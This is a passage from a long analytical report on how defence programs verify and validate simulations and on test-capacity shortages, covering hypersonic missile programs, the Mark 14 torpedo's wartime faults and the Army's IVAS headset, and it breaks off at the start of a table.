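Anyone who wants to use a model must state what kind of problem it will address, how they will run it and which outputs they need. A model that is good enough for choosing between two wing shapes may be too inaccurate for deciding whether the aircraft is safe to fly. The instruction lets officials match the amount of checking to the decision's importance and risk. It also recommends the templates in MIL-STD-3022, a military standard for documenting the three steps.

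Stricter rules apply when simulated results replace real data that an operational or live-fire test requires. The Department of Defense's manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.102, 2024) requires testers to decide at the start how much uncertainty they can accept. Engineers must list the conditions under which they will check the model and explain how much of the intended use real data will cover. The manual also applies to highly secret programs, so the Air Force would have to follow it before using the B-21's models in place of real operational tests.

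The manual forbids engineers to validate a model with the data they used to build, fit or train it. This rule is especially important for AI models that learn from test results. A team that trains a model on all its flight data has none left to check it with. The team must either set some aside from the start, which leaves less for training, or fly again.

In 2025 the Department of Defense's developmental and operational test offices jointly published the *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook*, which gives advice on building, using and accrediting simulations.

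### NASA's graded scale

NASA first issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The standard rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the model's track record.

For validation, the 2008 version gives a model a 1 if it agrees with simple reference cases, a 2 if it matches experiments or other models on small component problems, a 3 if it matches experiments on the problem of interest, and a 4 if it matches real-world data. The overall grade is the lowest of the eight, so excellent code can't make up for a lack of relevant experiments.

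Grades like these give a decision-maker more information than a simple approval. The JSE's model of the F-35 might earn a high grade for validation, because engineers could compare it with real flights. A simulated battle against dozens of modern threats would earn a lower one, because no range could stage such a battle for comparison, which is why the team built the simulator.

### A prediction of 105 and a measurement of 100

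The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a standard method, V&V 20, for comparing a prediction with a measurement. Suppose a model predicts that a missile's skin will warm by 105 degrees, and a test measures 100. The difference is

E = 105 − 100 = 5

Part of that difference may come from sources other than a fault in the model. Suppose the computer's approximations contribute an uncertainty of 2 degrees, imperfectly known inputs such as air density contribute 3, and the sensor contributes 2. If these errors are independent, they combine in the same way as the errors in the warhead laboratories' U:

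u = √(2² + 3² + 2²) = √17 ≈ 4.1

The model's own error is then probably between 5 − 4.1 and 5 + 4.1 degrees, or 0.9 and 9.1 degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve, that range has about a two in three chance of containing the model's error. Doubling the 4.1-degree uncertainty widens the range to between −3.2 and 13.2 degrees and raises the chance to about 95%.

The best estimate is therefore that the model predicts 5 degrees too high. The wider range includes zero, so the test doesn't prove the model right or wrong. V&V 20 sets no pass mark, because the acceptable error depends on how the model will be used. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 15 degrees could accept the model under these conditions, but one who can tolerate only 10 would need more evidence.

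The table shows how the result would change if the difference stayed at 5 degrees and the uncertainties changed. All figures are in degrees.

| Invented case | Computing | Inputs | Sensor | Combined (u) | Model error (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.1 | −3.2 to 13.2 |
| Perfect computing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 | −2.2 to 12.2 |
| Better-known inputs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 to 11.0 |
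| All three halved | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 9.1 |
| Poor sensor | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10.6 | −16.3 to 26.3 |

Unlimited computing would reduce the uncertainty only from 4.1 to 3.6 degrees, because the rest comes from the inputs and the sensor. Halving all three uncertainties would show that the model predicts too much heat. With the poor sensor, the same 5-degree difference looks insignificant, even though nobody has learned more about the model.

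### Designs unlike anything in the data

A comparison like this covers only the conditions tested. If a model has done well at 300 and 400 knots, engineers have good reason to interpolate and trust it at 350. Extrapolating to 1,200 knots is riskier because air behaves differently above the speed of sound.

Before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, engineers used a simulation to assess an impact far larger than those it had been checked against. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and they estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a program called Crater. They had checked Crater against debris of about three cubic inches, and they estimated that the foam was about 640 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces.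 The foam had broken a panel of a different material on the wing's front edge, and the shuttle was destroyed on reentry. Investigators later fired foam at a similar panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

An AI designer could leave the tested region without anyone noticing, because a design has many features. Suppose past tests cover 80% of the possible range for each of ten features, such as wing sweep and skin thickness. A design chosen at random would fall within the tested range on all ten only 11% of the time (0.8^10). Even then, the combination of features might be untested.

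A large search also tends to pick designs that the model overrates. Suppose an AI system compares 1,000 designs that would all score 100 in a physical test, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The design that looks best would have a predicted score of about 116, or about 124 if the system compared a million designs. Real designs differ, so a search can still find improvements, but the winner will usually do worse in a test than the model predicted. Engineers can limit the problem by testing a few of the leading designs and correcting the model before they search again.

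### How far the laws of physics carry over

Defenders of simulation can reply that many models rest on physical laws, which hold for new designs as well as old ones. For example, a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so engineers who measure it at 50 kilometres can calculate that it will be 16 times weaker at 100. Extending a straight line through measurements at 40 and 50 kilometres would instead give a negative echo at 100, which is impossible. The Pentagon's manual allows engineers to use physical laws to extrapolate to conditions without real data, provided they understand the model's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

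The T-7A's faults show both the strength and the limits of the argument. The laws of motion correctly implied that light pilots would face greater risk in an ejection. The laws of airflow are also well known, yet the models did not predict wing rock well. Simulating the flow near a stall in full detail would take too much computing, so engineers use approximations for turbulence that are adjusted to fit earlier experiments and may not suit a new shape.

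The JSE has a similar mixture. Its developers can use physics to model how a radar signal travels, but not how an enemy's software will interpret the echo or when an enemy commander will fire. They depend on intelligence for those, and under the Pentagon's instruction the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether models of foreign forces are valid. An enemy can also change its software or tactics after the agency has approved the model.

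When engineers can't test a whole system, the manual suggests dividing the model into parts and checking each part and the connections between them. For an unusual AI-designed missile, they could test the material in a furnace, the shape in a wind tunnel and the guidance software on a bench. Each test would reduce how far the model has to extrapolate, and would cost less than a flight. Engineers would still rely on the model for any effect that appears only when the parts work together, such as a hot fin that bends and changes the airflow over the missile.

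## Hypersonic missiles and the shortage of tunnels, ranges and flight tests

A hypersonic missile flies through the atmosphere at more than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound, and can change course in flight. Engineers can't simulate such flights well and get few chances to run real ones, so a shortage of test capacity should limit these missiles if it limits any weapon.

The United States is developing two main kinds of hypersonic missile. In a boost-glide weapon, a rocket carries a glide body to the edge of space, and the glide body then steers to the target without an engine. A hypersonic cruise missile uses a rocket to reach high speed, then switches to a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. GAO's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2024) notes that American research from the 1950s to the 1980s produced no usable weapon, and that experimental vehicles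 flown between 2001 and 2014 had mixed results.

### Hot air and turbulent flow

Air that hits the nose of a missile slows almost to a stop, and its energy of motion becomes heat. If air were a simple gas, its temperature there would be

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and M is the Mach number. At a height of 30 kilometres, where T is about 225, the formula gives 1,350 kelvins at Mach 5 and 4,700 at Mach 10. Steel melts at about 1,800. The Army has put the top speed of its Dark Eagle missile at Mach 17 or more, according to TWZ's *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile*. At that speed the formula gives 13,000.

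The real temperature is much lower, because breaking up the molecules in very hot air absorbs energy. Oxygen molecules start to break up at around 2,500 kelvins and nitrogen at around 4,000. When the loose atoms reach the missile's skin, some recombine and release that energy there. The number that recombine depends on the skin's material and how worn it is. A simulation has to include the rate of each reaction, and scientists know some of the rates only roughly.

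The thin layer of air next to the missile's skin flows smoothly near the nose but becomes turbulent further back, where it can heat the skin several times as fast. No one can reliably predict where the change will happen, because it depends on details as small as a step between two panels. Heat also erodes and roughens the skin, which can bring on turbulence sooner and speed up the erosion, so a small early error in the prediction can become a large one by the end of the flight.

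The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran into these problems with its experimental glider, the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2. It flew two of them, in 2010 and 2011, and lost contact with each after about nine minutes. Reviewers concluded that the first had swung sideways more than predicted and begun a roll that its controls could not stop. Engineers corrected that fault, but on the second flight much more of the skin peeled away than they had expected. AI trained on measurements of where the airflow turns turbulent might improve such predictions, but there have been few flights to provide that data.

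### Speed, temperature and time

No wind tunnel can reproduce a whole hypersonic flight, partly because it would need too much power. At Mach 10 and a height of 30 kilometres, a glider meets air with a density of about 0.018 kilograms per cubic metre at 3,000 metres per second. To blow air at the glider in the same way, a tunnel would need

½ × 0.018 × 3,000³ ≈ 240 million watts

for every square metre of its cross-section, about the output of a mid-sized power station. At that speed, a flight over Dark Eagle's full range of 1,725 miles would last about 15 minutes. Each kind of facility therefore leaves something out.

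| Facility | What it reproduces well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional hypersonic tunnel | Mach number and the forces on a model | Most of the heat; runs usually last seconds |
| Shock tunnel | Speed and temperature together | Time; runs last thousandths of a second |
| Arc-heated tunnel | Heating of a material sample for minutes | The airflow around a complete missile |
| Rocket sled track | The impact of a full-size warhead | The thin air of high altitudes |
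| Flight test | All of these conditions together | Close inspection, because the missile is usually lost |

Conventional tunnels reach high Mach numbers partly by letting gas expand until it is very cold. Sound travels more slowly in cold gas, so the flow reaches a high Mach number at a moderate speed. A tunnel in Maryland can reach Mach 18, according to the DoD Inspector General (2022). Noise from the tunnel walls can make the flow over a model turn turbulent earlier than it would in flight. Engineers therefore combine results from several facilities in a computer model.

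### Waiting a year for a tunnel

The United States has about 40 ground facilities suitable for hypersonic work, many of them decades old, according to the policy proposal *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*. It says the arc-heated tunnels in operation "can be counted on one hand", and quotes people in the industry as saying that nearly every suitable wind tunnel is booked at least a year ahead. The proposal argues for more spending, but official evidence supports its account of the equipment.

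The Inspector General examined six facilities run by the Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex. Staff at one said that when equipment broke, they often had to order custom-made parts, which could take up to six months to arrive. The Pentagon had neglected such facilities in the early 2000s, when it had few plans for hypersonic weapons and was spending money on the war on terror. Demand rose quickly from the mid-2010s, and several weapon programs began competing for the same tunnels.

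The complex also had no integrated record of delays, cancellations and rejected requests. Its commander promised one by the end of March 2022. Without such a record, officials could not measure the shortage, and the claim of year-long waits rests on what customers say.

A simple model of a queue shows how waits can become so long. Suppose a tunnel can run c tests a year and receives d requests, with both the requests and the length of the tests varying at random. The average wait in years is then

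wait = d/(c(c − d))

The table uses invented figures.

| Invented case | Requests a year (d) | Capacity a year (c) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some time to spare | 40 | 50 | 4 weeks |
| Nearly full | 48 | 50 | 25 weeks |
| One more request | 49 | 50 | 51 weeks |
| The same, with 10% more capacity | 49 | 55 | 8 weeks |
| More requests than capacity | 51 | 50 | Keeps growing |

AI could lengthen the queue, because teams that design faster will ask for tests more often. But a little extra capacity can shorten the wait a great deal, and a tunnel might gain 10% more capacity just by keeping spare parts in stock. Real waits are less extreme than the formula predicts, because managers plan ahead and let urgent programs go first.

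GAO's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2021) counted 70 American efforts to develop hypersonic weapons and related technology, at a cost of almost $15 billion over ten years. In the same period, the Pentagon's test managers set aside about $1 billion to modernise facilities for hypersonic testing. In 2021 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned that equipment at military test ranges was ageing and that housing, energy projects and commercial radio signals were encroaching on the ranges.

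Since then the Pentagon has invested in high-speed wind tunnels and agreed to share facilities with Australia and Britain, but suitable ranges and flight corridors are still scarce, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional report examines hypersonic weapons development and strategic implications*. A Pentagon review this year found that infrastructure at the department's research and test sites was deteriorating. Air Force Times quotes the review as saying that major construction projects "continually slip" because the armed services move the money to more immediate needs.

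### Ships, drones and safety reviews

A flight test of Dark Eagle can need a corridor more than 2,000 miles long. GAO cites this length as one reason the tests are difficult and expensive, since crews must place sensors along the whole route. The Pentagon has relied on a line of instrumented ships that take days to get into position. A ship sailing at 15 knots takes about four days to cover a distance equal to Dark Eagle's range, while a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, takes about five hours. The Pentagon's SkyRange program is equipping Global Hawks to replace the ships.

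Drones do not remove the other causes of delay. Safety analysts must work out where debris would fall if a flight went wrong, and range staff must keep ships and aircraft out of that area. *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop* says that the safety analysis and instruments for a test can take months to prepare. Companies facing a long wait apply to several ranges at once, which duplicates the reviews and slows everyone down. Even if better simulation can't replace the flight, it could make the safety calculations more precise, which would allow a smaller exclusion zone.

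The shortage affects slower weapons too. DOT&E found that the range and other abilities of the AARGM-ER, a new missile for attacking air-defence radars, exceed what most test ranges can handle, according to FlightGlobal.

### Dark Eagle and Conventional Prompt Strike

The Army's Dark Eagle and the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike use the same missile with different launchers. The Army planned to conduct three flight tests and then give the weapon to its first unit in fiscal 2023. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) and includes the Navy's April 2025 flight.

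| Date | Result | Months since last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Booster failed, so the glide body could not separate | – |
| June 2022 | First test of the complete missile failed | 8 |
| March 2023 | Called off during pre-flight checks | 9 |
| September 2023 | Called off during pre-flight checks | 6 |
| June 2024 | Success, from Hawaii to the Marshall Islands | 9 |
| December 2024 | Success, the first with the Army's launcher | 6 |
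| April 2025 | Success, with the Navy's launch method | 4 |
| March 2026 | Success | 11 |

No missile was launched for two years after the June 2022 failure. GAO reports that the Army had to resolve problems with the launcher and the quality of the missiles, and that the two services stopped production until the missile had flown successfully. That pause later caused a shortage of missiles. The Navy's April 2025 flight was slightly late because the contractor took longer than expected to finish the missile, and production problems also delayed the test of a slightly modified version until early 2026.

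Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven of the missiles a year, about half the Navy's target of 12, according to DefenseScoop (2026). At that rate, each flight test uses nearly two months of production, and the eight missiles for one Army battery take about 15 months to build. Navy officials list the supply of missiles for testing as a major risk. Even if a range were available every week, the program would have too few missiles to test that often.

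The missile's price also discourages testing. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that a similar missile would cost $41 million apiece if the Pentagon bought 300, and Army officials have said that each of their first eight will cost more. The first launch from a destroyer also requires a refitted ship, and GAO found in July that the refit of the three destroyers for the missile is 24 months behind schedule.

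Neither service has invested much in computer models that could reduce the number of flight tests it needs. The Navy dropped plans for a digital twin of the whole missile because of cost and time, though it is working on twins of major components. The Army plans only three batteries of its weapon and decided that a twin was not worthwhile for so few.

### ARRW, shelved and revived

The Air Force attempted flight tests more often with the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW), a boost-glide missile carried by the B-52 bomber. It made ten attempts between April 2021 and March 2024, about one every four months. The first three failed. In April 2021 the missile did not leave the bomber, in July it dropped but its motor did not ignite, and in December the crew aborted the launch. The booster then worked twice in 2022, and the first complete missile flew successfully in December 2022.

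The next complete missile failed in March 2023. Soon afterwards the Air Force said it would finish the tests but did not plan to buy the weapon. It conducted three more test flights without announcing whether they had met their objectives.

The Air Force later changed its mind and asked Congress for money to start production in fiscal 2026. Harper (2026) reported in *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program* that it awarded Lockheed Martin a $694 million production contract on 29 September and announced it four weeks later. The contract came 30 months after the last of the ten flight attempts, so changes of plan and budgeting took almost as long as the attempts themselves, which had taken 35 months. Carlton Haelig of the Center for a New American Security told Harper that the services sometimes keep weapons in development longer than necessary. The Air Force has not said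 how many missiles it is buying or when they will arrive.

### What the failures had in common

The two programs had eight unsuccessful attempts between them. Six went wrong before the glide body could begin its own flight, three during ARRW's launch or ignition, one in Dark Eagle's booster and two during Dark Eagle's pre-flight checks. The Pentagon did not publicly explain the other two in detail. It has not publicly attributed any of the eight to the physics of hypersonic flight, unlike the two losses of DARPA's glider.

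This suggests that more careful manufacturing and more ground tests would have saved much of the time. *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop* similarly says that failed boosters and detached fins have wasted expensive flights that should have tested something new. AI could help by checking designs, inspection records and launch software for such mistakes.

But a flight test can't expose a fault in the heat shield if the booster fails first, so the test record may understate problems with the physics of hypersonic flight. The Army and Navy also avoided some of those problems by choosing a glide body based on an earlier design by the Army and Sandia. An unfamiliar shape proposed by AI might fail as DARPA's gliders did, and engineers would need flights in which the booster worked to find out.

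### Fewer flights for a late missile

Raytheon received the contract for the Air Force's other hypersonic weapon, the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM), in 2022, under a fast-track scheme that allows five years to develop a prototype. Finalising the design took longer than planned, so the Air Force cut flight tests from seven to five, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO*. AI might have prevented this cut by speeding up the design.

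The program considers the first three flights critical to its decision on whether to start buying HACM in fiscal 2027, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Suppose one missile in ten has a certain fault, and that any flight of a faulty missile reveals it. The chance that at least one of n flights reveals the fault is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 27% for three flights, 41% for five and 52% for seven. Ground tests can raise these odds, but flights alone would probably miss the fault.

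The Air Force confirmed this autumn that it had begun flight-testing the missile in Australia and had released it at least once. It did not say where or when, and it is unclear whether the missile flew under its own power, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. Air Force tests new Mach 7 hypersonic cruise missile in Australia*.

### In service before the test office could judge it

DOT&E said in its fiscal 2025 report, made public this year, that it had too little data to judge whether Dark Eagle is effective in combat, whether its crews can keep it working, or whether it can survive enemy action. DOT&E expects to have enough data only when operational tests end, between January and March 2027, according to its *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026) called this another troubling sign for a country trying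 to catch up with China and Russia.

The Army put its Dark Eagle hypersonic missile into service before operational testing was due to finish. It activated the first battery last December without its missiles, according to Sandboxx's *Military still faces delays in its hypersonic weapon programs*. On 30 November, Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* quoted Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the program, as saying, "It is fully fielded. It is ready to go." Early flight failures had delayed the weapon by more than two years.

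DOT&E has no direct evidence of how much damage the missile does to a target, one of the main gaps in the test data, because the early sled and flight tests did not include realistic targets. Without that evidence, planners may fire too many missiles or too few. To find a cheaper way to test the warhead, the Navy tried firing it from a large gun in Arizona in June 2025, and it planned to use the method against a set of targets in fiscal 2026, according to DOT&E's *Conventional Prompt Strike (CPS)*. If the gun reproduces the impact well enough, the Navy can learn about the warhead without using up a missile or waiting for a range.

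Enemy defences are harder to imitate. DOT&E warned in 2022 that tests could not adequately represent strikes on targets protected by radar and other sensors (Stars and Stripes, 2022). The Navy plans to rely partly on simulation to represent these defences, as the F-35 program did.

### From five flights a year to fifty

*Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, written around the beginning of 2025, put the American rate at about five hypersonic flight tests a year. The Pentagon planned to raise it to roughly 50, mainly through the Multi-Service Advanced Capability Hypersonic Test Bed (MACH-TB). The American X-15 rocket plane made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968, or about 20 a year.

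MACH-TB flies experiments on commercial rockets. Its first suborbital flight was on a Rocket Lab vehicle in June 2023 (Albon, 2023, *Rocket Lab launch supports Pentagon's hypersonic testing push*). A separate test bed for the Missile Defense Agency first flew a year later. Satellites tracked it, so the flight also tested the sensors meant to detect enemy missiles (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*).

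Reusable aircraft could make such flights even cheaper, because engineers get the vehicle back and can examine its skin. Stratolaunch drops an uncrewed rocket plane, Talon-A2, from a large carrier aircraft. Talon-A2 exceeded Mach 5 and landed on a runway in December 2024 and again in March 2025.

The flights announced in 2025 fell far short of the target of 50, though there may also have been secret ones. Even 50 flights would not amount to 50 tests of Dark Eagle, because the test beds mostly carry components such as heat-shield materials and sensors on other companies' rockets. These flights can show whether a material survives and provide the flight data that AI models lack, but they would not reveal a fault in Dark Eagle's booster.

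*Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop* also says that China tests hypersonic systems 20 times as often as the United States. American officials have made similar claims for years. In 2021 General John Hyten, then the second-highest US military officer, said that the United States had conducted nine hypersonic tests in five years and China had conducted hundreds. Neither comparison listed the flights or defined a test, so the ratio is unreliable, although China probably does test much more. China also has large modern facilities, including the JF-22 shock tunnel in Beijing, which its builders say can simulate speeds up to Mach 30.

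American missiles may need more testing than Chinese ones to reach the same level of confidence. Russia and China are developing gliders for nuclear warheads, but the United States is not known to be doing so. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that American gliders may therefore have to be more accurate.

### Blackbeard and cheaper missiles

Castelion, a California start-up, is trying to avoid the shortage by making a missile cheap enough to fly often. Early flights of its hypersonic missile, Blackbeard, tested subsystems that the company makes itself, according to *The US Navy Is Testing A New Hypersonic Missile On The F/A-18* (Kantor, 2026). A company that makes its own parts can change a design after a flight without waiting for a supplier. In August the Navy ordered 50 early missiles and engineering support for $89.99 million, or about $1.8 million per missile with the support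 included.

The Navy could buy about 22 Blackbeards for the $41 million that one missile like Dark Eagle might cost. By the earlier formula, 22 flights would have a 90% chance of revealing a fault that affects one missile in ten. A company that can afford that many flights can also risk a failure on each and spend less time on analysis beforehand.

A missile that flies often in tests must still pass the later steps. Blackbeard has reached at least captive-carry testing, in which a Navy F/A-18 carries the missile without releasing it, according to Aviation Week's *Air-launched Blackbeard Missile Shown In Flight Testing*. The Navy wants a limited stock ready for use within two years (Trevithick 2026, *Blackbeard Low-Cost Hypersonic Missile Testing On The F/A-18 Super Hornet Has Begun*). Before then, the Navy has to show that the missile can leave the aircraft safely and withstand life at sea.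 Blackbeard also seems likely to fly much more slowly than Dark Eagle, in which case engineers would learn little from its flights about Dark Eagle's heat shield.

Higher production could ease the shortage of test missiles. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes a Navy plan to buy 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles by the end of fiscal 2031 for $10.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each, according to *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026). If factories can build that many, an average of 900 a year, setting aside one in a hundred would allow nine test flights a year, more than the whole country was conducting at the start of 2025.

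## The Mark 14 torpedo and the IVAS headset, whose defects appeared in realistic use

In the 1930s, the US Navy's new Mark 14 torpedo seemed too expensive and scarce to use up in tests, as hypersonic missiles do today. It was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. According to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the Navy needed 21 months of war to find and fix the torpedo's three serious faults.

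The US Army tested its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) far more realistically than the Mark 14 had been tested. IVAS goggles overlay maps, night-vision images and the view from a rifle sight on what a soldier sees. Soldiers found the system's main faults at training bases, before anyone had to fight with it.

### Why the Navy hardly fired live torpedoes

A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Naval Undersea Museum adds that the Navy feared running down its small stock. Crews therefore replaced the warhead with a liquid-filled exercise head for practice shots. The head expelled the liquid at the end of the run, so the torpedo floated up for reuse. Crews also set torpedoes to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either.

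Secrecy made realistic tests even rarer. The Mark 14 had a magnetic exploder, meant to detonate the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where there is no armour. In May 1926 the Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, fired two live torpedoes with this exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. Newport did not repeat the test before the war, and the fleet did not receive the exploder until the summer of 1941, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance.

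*A New Perspective* points out that the Bureau later accepted a 50% success rate when it put another new fuse into production. But two shots are weak evidence of a success rate. An exploder that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time would each produce one success in two shots 18% of the time. The 1926 test also used an older torpedo, the Mark 10, which was about ten knots slower than the Mark 14.

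Twenty live shots would have cost $200,000 in torpedoes, about 0.06% of the U.S. Navy's average yearly budget at the time. Japan's navy did fire live torpedoes extensively at target ships, and its torpedoes were reliable (Cox, 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*).

### Three faults that hid one another

In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending the Philippine island of Luzon fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. In January 1942 the Bureau of Ordnance sent a team to Pearl Harbor to investigate. One of its officers secretly set a gyroscope backwards to test a crew. The crew noticed at once, but his report still blamed the crews.

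Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Australia, believed his captains' complaints that the torpedoes ran too deep. On 20 June 1942 he had a submarine fire at a fishing net 850 yards away. A torpedo set to run at 10 feet cut the net at 25, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The average error was about 11 feet. The Bureau objected that the test torpedoes were badly balanced, so Lockwood corrected the balance and got the same result. After the head of the Navy intervened, the Bureau ran its own tests and on 1 August accepted that the torpedo ran 10 feet too deep. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, about a year's production.

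A torpedo judges its depth from the pressure of the water, but its own movement changes that pressure. At 46 knots, or 23.7 metres per second, the water striking the nose adds as much pressure as an extra depth of

h = v²/2g = 23.7²/(2 × 9.81) ≈ 29 metres

or about 94 feet. Near the tail, where the Mark 14 had its sensor, the pressure is lower than in still water. An error only about a tenth as large as the one at the nose was enough to send the torpedo ten feet too deep. The error grows with the square of speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. The warhead was also heavier than the exercise head, which made the problem worse.

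Newport missed the error because its depth recorder had the same fault. The recorder sat on the exercise head where moving water lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the torpedo's own depth sensor, so both gave nearly the same wrong depth. Both would have read correctly in a tank of still water. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, but it discounted the results when they contradicted the recorder. In 1938 destroyer crews off California recovered practice torpedoes with mud on their noses from water 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance and rough handling.

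Once crews knew about the error, they could set the torpedo ten feet shallower. In late 1942 the Navy sent out kits for moving the sensor's opening to a place where the pressure was close to that of still water.

Torpedoes then began to explode before they reached their targets. The magnetic exploder detected changes in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field near a steel hull. At high latitudes, where the field points steeply downwards, the change is sharpest almost directly below the keel. Closer to the equator, it is weaker and less centred below the keel. A torpedo at the correct, shallower depth also entered the ship's magnetic field some distance from the hull and could explode up to 50 feet short. This fault had gone unnoticed while the torpedoes ran too deep. The exploder had also made the depth error harder to notice, because it sometimes damaged a ship that the torpedo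 should have hit but had passed beneath.

Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early, and only one carrier suffered damage, which was light. On 24 June, almost 11 months after the Bureau had accepted the depth error, the commander of the Pacific Fleet ordered his submarines to switch the magnetic device off (*Torpedoes* gives the date as 24 July). The Bureau had better versions of the device by the autumn, but the submariners no longer trusted it.

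Without the magnetic device, a torpedo exploded only if hitting the ship set off its contact exploder, and many that hit did not explode. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large tanker. The crew counted 12 hits, but only the first two groups of torpedoes exploded, and the tanker stayed afloat. The captain took his last torpedo home for inspection.

Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had three torpedoes fired at an underwater cliff on 31 August. The third did not explode, and a diver attached a line to its live warhead so the crew could raise it and take it apart. His staff also dropped warheads without explosives onto steel plates. *Torpedoes* says they fell 900 feet, but this is probably an error for 90. A warhead dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's own speed.

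These experiments showed that a direct hit bent or jammed the guides of the firing pin, which moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. A glancing hit put less force on the guides and usually set off the torpedo, so well-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. The same mechanism had worked in a torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots, but at the Mark 14's 46.3 knots the forces were about 1.9 times as great, or (46.3/33.5)². Lockwood told captains to aim for glancing hits while his workshops made a lighter pin, and the Navy had a permanent fix by October.

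The experiments took days. Most of the 21 months were spent persuading the Bureau and discovering the faults one after another. If each of the three mechanisms worked half the time, one torpedo in eight would succeed. Fixing the depth alone would raise that only to one in four, so crews would still see mostly failures. Simulations and bench tests avoid this problem because engineers can examine an exploder without first making the torpedo run at the right depth.

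### Goggles that made soldiers sick

The Army planned to give IVAS, which Microsoft adapted from its HoloLens headset, to more than 100,000 soldiers. In March 2019 soldiers and marines tried an early version in Virginia, where they navigated across country, cleared six rooms of virtual enemies and looked for people hiding in the dark. Their survey answers were mostly favourable, according to DOT&E's *IVAS* for fiscal 2019. DOT&E still recommended testing platoons with the goggles and one without them against a strong mock enemy, and comparing the results. A second trial that autumn exposed several problems. The Army told Janes that it had fixed most of them or would do so before soldiers received the goggles.

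In December 2020 the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 IVAS headsets. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) warned that the Army had never decided how many soldiers had to find the headsets acceptable, and that it could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment soldiers might not want to use. The Army called this "inflammatory", according to FedScoop's *Army's futuristic IVAS headset could be a waste of $22B*.

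The main operational test took place at Fort Bragg in North Carolina in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition with each set of equipment on three ranges, alone, in pairs and in squads, by day and night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* for fiscal 2022 does not give the number of soldiers, but a US infantry company usually has 100 to 200.

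The company did better on its missions with the old equipment. On the range for pairs, soldiers using IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. A majority reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, eyestrain, nausea, dizziness or neck strain. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) reported that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms within three hours. That is more than 40% of all the soldiers. DOT&E has not published separate figures for each symptom.

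The Army responded with two new versions. Version 1.1 had a better low-light sensor and was meant to break down less often, while version 1.2 had a new shape to make it easier to wear. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* for fiscal 2023 said an operational test of version 1.2 would take place in early 2025.

Neither that test nor one of version 1.1 took place. GAO reported in July 2026 that version 1.2 had not adequately solved the problems with low light and weight, and that the Army would not issue any version to its troops. Almost 10,000 sets of the first two versions are obsolete and will stay in storage. In April 2025 the Army approved transferring the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, a defence technology company. The Army plans to use 400 sets of version 1.2 to help design a successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command.

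GAO puts the cost of IVAS at $1.8 billion, about a twelfth of the sum the Inspector General thought was at risk. The Army probably saved a great deal of money because of the soldiers' verdict, but it would have saved more if it had waited for that verdict before buying thousands of sets.

### Sorting the faults by cause

The table groups the faults of both weapons by cause. A few come from related devices or from less serious problems.

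| Cause | Examples | What a simulation would have needed | Could an AI designer have supplied it? |
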